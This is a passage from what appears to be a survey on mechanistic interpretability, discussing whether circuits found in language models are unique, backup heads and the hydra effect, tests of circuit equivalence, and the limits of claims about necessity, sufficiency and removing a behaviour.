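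Another of their experiments linked a structural difference to a functional one. The circuits for proofs that combine two rules included components absent from the circuits for either rule alone. Removing these components from the sparse model reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. The extra components therefore contributed something specific to combining the rules.

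### Backup heads and the hydra effect

A model can also have several circuits for one task because some components compensate for the loss of others, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same pattern for whole attention layers in the language model Chinchilla 7B, where knocking out one layer increased the effect of another. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that had earlier been proposed as the cause.

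Compensation makes it hard to say whether the component responsible for an answer is the layer that has the effect in the intact model or the layer that could replace it. A circuit that contains only the regular components can also be incomplete. For IOI, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) identified heads that become important after the regular ones are knocked out. Knocking out its eight highest-ranked heads had nearly the same effect as knocking out the known backups.

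Chen and colleagues argue that compensation does not explain their low-overlap IOI circuits. They say backup heads are largely inactive until something damages the main mechanism, whereas their alternative circuits are all active in normal operation.

Testing a circuit in isolation cannot show that two circuits normally work side by side, because setting more than 96% of the model's edges to zero is the kind of damage that could activate a backup. That would require measuring both circuits in the intact model.

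The boundary between backups and normal operation is also less clear than the argument assumes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gradually changed the signal from an important component and measured how later components responded. Over the normal range of activations, a later component's contribution to the answer was roughly

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

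where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes the two answers, and −1 when it favours the wrong one. The constant γ is the strength of the connection between the two components.

Suppose "own" is 0.5 and γ is −1. In the intact model the later component contributes −0.5, so it works against the right answer. Without the signal it contributes +0.5. The component is active and follows the same rule in both states, although someone who compared only the two contributions might think a backup had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues found a reliable linear response in 68 of the 81 directions they examined in four larger models, mostly with negative γ. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative γ. We therefore can't tell an alternative mechanism from a compensating one by whether it is active in normal operation.

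When Chen and colleagues removed one of their IOI circuits, nothing took over, which counts against a simple backup explanation. As explained earlier, this also counts against the view that the two circuits work independently. However, the search had rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task, which may be why no backup was left. Chen and colleagues are right that their circuits need not be backups, but they have not ruled out the possibility.

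### When two interpretations are equivalent

All these tests approach the mechanism indirectly. Sun and Toneva start from the definition mentioned earlier, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method, called Congruity, estimates whether two models share an interpretation without saying what it is:

1. For each model, find components that do not matter for the task and alter them. This produces variants that should still implement the same algorithm.
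2. Compare hidden activations, by measuring how well a linear function can convert those of one network into those of another.
3. Check whether a model is closer to its own variant than to the other model. Repeat this many times in both directions.

If the two models implement the same algorithm, the score is near 1, because each model should be closer to its own variant about half the time. The score is 0 if a model is always closer to its own variant.

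Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its elements. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs that combined sorting and counting averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects degrees of similarity.

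One comparison on the IOI task covered models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Pairs of models from the same family had an average score of 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits for the task. There were unexplained exceptions, such as a higher score between Pythia-160m and GPT-2 medium.

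The experiments compare whole models, and nobody appears to have applied the method to two circuits within one model. One could do so by treating each circuit, with everything else ablated, as a separate network. The result would then also depend on the ablation, because ablation changes the activations the method compares.

Equivalence also depends on how detailed the interpretations are. At one extreme, an interpretation describes only the inputs and outputs, and every network that solves the task implements it. At the other, it specifies every operation, and only an identical network does. In the XOR example, $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ are equivalent if the interpretation is "return $x_2$", but not if it also lists the intermediate steps. Sun and Toneva argue that any useful definition of equivalence must first fix a level of detail.

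### Whether the studies conflict

The studies changed different things and used different standards, so their conclusions are less opposed than they sound.

| Study | What changed | Evidence on function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Accuracy on other frequency bands | Nearly equal on average |
| Mahale | Settings of the analysis | Right and wrong on the same prompts | Little more than chance |
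| Sheng and Fu | Share of weights set to zero | Close study of paired examples | Same general path, different components |
| Chen and colleagues | Penalty on edges already used | Accuracy of each circuit alone | High for both circuits |
| Sun and Toneva | Model and model family | Similarity of hidden activations | Similar within families, different between them |

The sharpest disagreement is between Bayat Makou and colleagues, who find one mechanism behind many circuits, and Mahale, who denies that the circuits are interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the ablation, measure and threshold fixed for each model. Mahale changed all three, and circuits found with different ablations partly answer different questions. The tasks also differ. High accuracy is strong evidence that a copying circuit works, because it has to pick one word from the whole vocabulary, whereas an IOI circuit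 only has to prefer one of two names and can more easily succeed through a shortcut.

For copying, the evidence for one mechanism is fairly good, because the shared edges nearly suffice and include heads with a known copying role. Whether accurate IOI circuits share a mechanism is still open. Mahale's kappa is not enough to show that they use different mechanisms, nor are the high accuracies that Chen and colleagues report enough to show that they use the same one.

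A better test would take IOI circuits of equal size, found with the same ablation, and run them on prompts where different algorithms give different answers. For example, the earlier prompts in which both names occur twice would identify a circuit that only counts names. Circuits that give different answers on such prompts must compute different functions. If their answers agree, exchanging activations at intermediate steps could still distinguish them, as it would for $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$.

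## What a discovered circuit can be used to claim

Researchers often want to draw a conclusion from a single circuit, but two separate problems limit what they can conclude. The circuit may be worse than the best one, and several circuits may tie for best.

### Gaps and ties are independent

Two components are enough to produce a tie for the smallest faithful circuit. Suppose *a* and *b* carry the same signal and the output is max(*a*, *b*). The circuits {*a*} and {*b*} are both faithful, and no smaller circuit is. An exact solver would return one of them with an optimality gap of zero, and its output would not show that the other exists.

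A unique best circuit can also be out of reach. If the clique network from the hardness proofs contains only one group of *k* people who all know one another, its smallest circuit is unique, but nobody knows an efficient method for finding it in a large network. The earlier toy networks cover all four combinations:

| | The search finds a smallest circuit | The search returns a larger one |
|---|---|---|
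| One smallest circuit | Four-component network, trying *c* first: {*a*, *b*} | XOR network, greedy deletion: five components instead of {$v_1$} |
| Several smallest circuits | max(*a*, *b*), keeping one input: {*a*} | max(*a*, *b*), keeping both inputs: {*a*, *b*} |

Optimality gaps and non-uniqueness each make the other harder to detect. Two runs can return different circuits even when the smallest circuit is unique. In the XOR network, $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ and $\{v_1, v_4, v_5\}$ are both locally minimal, but $\{v_1\}$ is smaller than either and is the only circuit of its size.

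Failing to find a second circuit is weak evidence that none exists, because a search that can miss the best circuit can also miss others. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a second circuit exists, and the search would find it 20% of the time if it did. A failed search then lowers the chance only to 44%. If the detection rate were 90%, the chance would fall to 9%. This rate is usually unknown, but researchers could estimate it by planting a second circuit in a model and counting how often the search finds it.

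### From "faithful and small" to "the mechanism"

The step from a faithful, small circuit to "the mechanism" needs several premises, and the usual evaluation establishes only the first.

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. The circuit passes the faithfulness test on the sampled prompts. | Measured directly |
| 2. It also passes on other prompts that call for the same behaviour. | Often fails |
| 3. Its components do the same thing in the full model as they do when the rest is ablated. | Can fail, and rarely tested |
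| 4. No faithful circuit is smaller. | Fails for many circuits, and rarely proved for any |
| 5. No other circuit is equally small and faithful. | Fails in many small networks; unproved in large ones |
| 6. The model relies on its smallest faithful circuit. | No general reason to believe it |
| 7. Only one algorithm fits the circuit. | Can fail even if the circuit is unique |

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested the second premise with EAP-IG on 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models. Circuits from one variant were faithful to the other in fewer than half of cases. For some pairs of IOI variants, neither circuit worked on the other's prompts.

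The third premise can fail because an intervention may activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes how a patch can produce the expected output through one component that is disconnected from the output and another that is normally dormant. This can also happen within a single activation.

For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (*d*, *r*). The first is 1 or −1 depending on which name is the correct answer, but no later component uses it. The second is 0 on every real prompt, but a nonzero value would cause later components to change the answer. A researcher takes a prompt with *d* = 1 and replaces only the part of the activation along the direction (1, 1) with its value from a prompt with *d* = −1. This turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). Because *r* is no longer 0, the answer changes, although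 neither number affects the answer on real prompts. Copying both numbers would have given (−1, 0) and left the answer unchanged.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three assumptions behind conclusions from activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate dormant pathways, and the measure captures the behaviour of interest. Lin and Liu argue that a good faithfulness score does not by itself support any of these assumptions.

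None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section stating such assumptions, and five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without discussing the difference. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so these figures do not show how common the problem is. They also report no such section in a larger set of 30 papers, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not tell whether the main text had one.

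### Four claims and the tests they require

A circuit can support claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Test | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It suffices under this ablation. | Keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and score it on new prompts. | The circuit fails. |
| The full model needs it. | Ablate only the circuit and leave the rest intact. | The behaviour survives. |
| Every sufficient circuit uses it. | Solve the necessary-circuit query described below. | One sufficient circuit does without it. |
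| It is the algorithm. | Predict the effects of changing intermediate steps in the full model, including on inputs where rival algorithms disagree. | A prediction fails, or a rival algorithm predicts equally well. |

The first two claims, sufficiency and necessity, are independent. One input of an OR gate is sufficient to turn it on but not necessary, while one input of an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient. Necessity ranks higher here because it concerns the model's dependence on the circuit, while sufficiency describes a heavily damaged model.

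Testing whether a circuit is necessary for a task requires suitable controls. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that ablating the components that recur across a task's prompts reduced accuracy more than ablating the same number of random components. But the circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. These blocks are necessary for each task, but that doesn't make them a mechanism specific to any one task.

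Yavuz found a similar problem with the 12 neurons for capital cities described earlier. They had a much larger effect than random neurons, including on new questions, but the same neuron was the strongest for every question. He therefore recommends a second control that replaces the neurons' activations with those from other questions of the same kind.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that calling a circuit necessary is a claim about what would have happened on a particular prompt, which an average over prompts does not establish. A researcher can rerun the same prompt without the circuit, but must also specify what stays fixed. If later components can respond, backup heads may compensate for the missing circuit and hide the effect of removing it. If the researcher holds those components at their original values, the test measures only the circuit's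 direct effect on the output.

For the third claim, Adolfi and colleagues define the necessary-circuit query: given a network and a number *k*, find a set of at most *k* neurons that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. The query is NP-hard, and its answer may not be unique either. If we treat the XOR network's components as neurons, the smallest such sets are $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ and $\{v_1, v_4, v_5\}$.

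If the faithfulness test is monotone, every blocking set shares a component with every sufficient circuit. A single ablation is then enough to check whether a proposed set is blocking, though only for the inputs and type of ablation tested. Without monotonicity, this check can fail.

"Every sufficient circuit uses it" can also mean that every such circuit contains all of its components. This stronger claim is easy to refute, because if the model still works without one component, the rest of the model is a sufficient circuit that lacks it. None of the three core IOI edges is in every sufficient circuit, since Chen and colleagues could remove any one of them with almost no loss of accuracy. But the circuit that remains has more than 32,000 edges. A more useful claim would cover only circuits below a stated size, though testing it requires a search that may miss some of those circuits.

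The fourth claim requires both a set of edges and an interpretation at a stated level of detail. "The model returns the name that occurs once" is easier to support than an account of which heads detect the repetition, because it makes fewer predictions about intermediate steps.

### Declaring a behaviour removed

A developer who disables a faithful circuit for an unwanted behaviour has no good reason to assume the behaviour is gone until they test the altered model. For example, cutting any one edge of the three-edge IOI circuit disables that circuit but hardly affects the full model.

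If the developer tests the altered model and the behaviour has disappeared, the evidence is much better, because no other circuit produced the behaviour on those prompts, however many circuits the original model had. But the behaviour could still return in several ways.

A model may use different circuits on other prompts, as it apparently does on variants of the indirect object identification (IOI) task. A developer therefore has to test many phrasings, not only those used to find the circuit.

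Second, a low score does not show that the model has lost the information. With the three core edges removed, the model has an IOI accuracy of 31% but still distinguishes the two names, as noted earlier. Even if the score were near 50%, the information might still be present in the activations.

Third, a later change can restore the behaviour. Removing $v_2$ stops the XOR network from returning $x_2$. If someone later removes $v_3$ to make the network smaller, the remaining components return $x_2$ again. The developer would therefore have to repeat the tests after any pruning or further training.

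Even if the intervention passes all of these tests, the developer can claim only that the behaviour is absent from this version of the model on the kinds of prompts tested. The intervention may also have damaged other abilities, especially if it disabled components that many tasks share.

### Strict hypothesis tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn the requirements for a good circuit into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

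- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts. With the tolerance that Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit's share can be between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should be statistically independent of the original model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

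They applied these tests to six known circuits.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing repeated text | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The independence test can detect information about the task that remains after a circuit is removed and that an accuracy score misses. The IOI circuit fails this test, so removing it leaves some of that information in the model.

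Shi and colleagues also found that removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing equally many random edges from outside it. However, with interchange ablation, removing the IOI circuit or the later-year circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. The size of the damage is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's quality. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the later-year circuit could also be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

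A circuit may pass the equivalence or independence test only because there was too little data. Suppose the equivalence test tolerates a circuit scoring higher than the model on as few as 40% of prompts, and the circuit's true share is 35%. With 1,000 prompts, it would usually fail. With 20 prompts, it would typically score higher on 7 and pass, because that result is not unusual for a true share of 40%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also ignores the size of each difference, so a circuit that always scores 0.01 lower than the model would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass.

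The main drawback of strict criteria is that redundancy can leave no circuit that meets them all. If the output is max(*a*, *b*), removing {*a*} leaves the behaviour intact, so {*a*} fails independence. The circuit {*a*, *b*} contains an unnecessary component, so it fails minimality. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise gives redundant pathways as one reason strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to establish.

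Strict criteria don't guarantee uniqueness either. In the XOR network, each of the eight faithful circuits matches the full network exactly. Removing any one of these circuits from the network leaves components that always output 0, and no circuit contains an unnecessary component. All eight therefore meet the three criteria in their ideal form.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends also running the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. This tests whether the method would produce an equally convincing explanation of a network that has learned nothing, whereas Shi and colleagues' random circuits test whether a circuit is better than others in the same model. The random-weights test can expose false discoveries, but several circuits in a trained network could all pass it.

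### Accounting for the whole network

Méloux and colleagues suggest that ideas from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one, could reduce the number of acceptable explanations. Under the full theory, an explanation must account for every state of the network, and leaving out a component requires a causal justification. These requirements rule out {*a*} for max(*a*, *b*), because *b* can also produce the output. For the XOR network, they favour $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$, since changing any of these components changes the output.

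The drawback is that the explanation grows towards the size of the model. In the XOR network it is five times as large as the smallest circuit, and in a language model it might include most components. The interpretation may also remain ambiguous, as in the three-neuron network that fits both an OR and an AND description. Researchers must also limit how activations can represent an algorithm's variables, because without such limits almost any algorithm fits any network.

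### Prediction and control

Another view is that uniqueness does not matter as long as an explanation helps predict or change what the model does. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the company's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress on proxy tasks that stand in for the real goal. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work on a Claude model's awareness of being tested, in which adding a simple vector to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

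This view fits many uses of circuits. If disabling some components reliably stops a harmful behaviour and does no other damage, it may not matter in practice that the original model contains another faithful circuit. Méloux and colleagues describe how the same view helped settle a dispute about patches that activate dormant pathways. Defenders of one such method replied that its explanations still allowed prediction and control, even if they misrepresented the model's normal computation.

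However, success on the tested inputs gives little reason to expect success on others. In the XOR network, $v_4$ and $v_5$ predict the output as well as $v_1$ does when $x_1$ is 0, but they are always wrong when $x_1$ is 1. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues more generally that good results on a proxy task justify a broader conclusion only if they rule out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. It cites model edits that stopped working when users rephrased the prompt.

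The objection is sound, but finding a unique circuit would not fully answer it, because a circuit that is unique on one set of prompts may also fail on another. Both approaches need tests on new inputs, especially those on which the competing explanations disagree.

### Living with several explanations

Philosophers of science have long discussed contrastive underdetermination, in which the evidence does not single out one theory. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. Explanatory pluralism is the related view that several explanations can be acceptable together because they serve different purposes or simplify in different ways.

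Pluralism resolves some conflicts between circuits. For example, "$v_1$ suffices" and "$v_2$ and $v_4$ suffice" are both true of the XOR network. But Méloux and colleagues fixed the purpose and the kind of simplification in advance and still found several explanations, so differences of purpose cannot explain why there were several. Accepting all of them means giving up the claim that any one is the mechanism.

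In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose choosing between rival explanations by their virtues, such as accuracy on known data, success on new data and simplicity. These virtues can conflict, and even simplicity has several meanings. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe what a head does and 8 bits to specify where it is. A circuit of three heads that do different things then takes 324 bits to describe. A circuit of ten heads that all do the same thing takes only 180, because the description includes their shared function only once. The first circuit has fewer parts but the second has the shorter description, so choosing the simpler circuit requires deciding which kind of simplicity matters more.

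### Reporting a family of circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues describe circuit discovery as sampling from a class of circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable, which they compare to degeneracy in biology. If that description is right, a researcher should run the search several times and report each circuit it finds, its performance, how often each edge appears across the circuits, and the results of a separate test of the shared edges.

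An edge that appears in every run may still not be necessary. If an edge chosen in advance appears in all 20 of 20 independent runs, the 95% lower confidence limit for its frequency is about 86%, so up to about one run in seven might omit it. The frequency also describes only what this search method tends to find, and another method might find circuits that this one never returns.

For groups of neurons, Yavuz recommends reporting the sizes of all subsets that change the answer, along with the strength of the model's original preference. That strength affects how replaceable the neurons seem.

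A family of circuits also takes more work to find and interpret than a single circuit. Twenty runs of Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, for example, would take about 22,400 processor-hours. Researchers would then have to explain 20 circuits, and explaining even one is often difficult.
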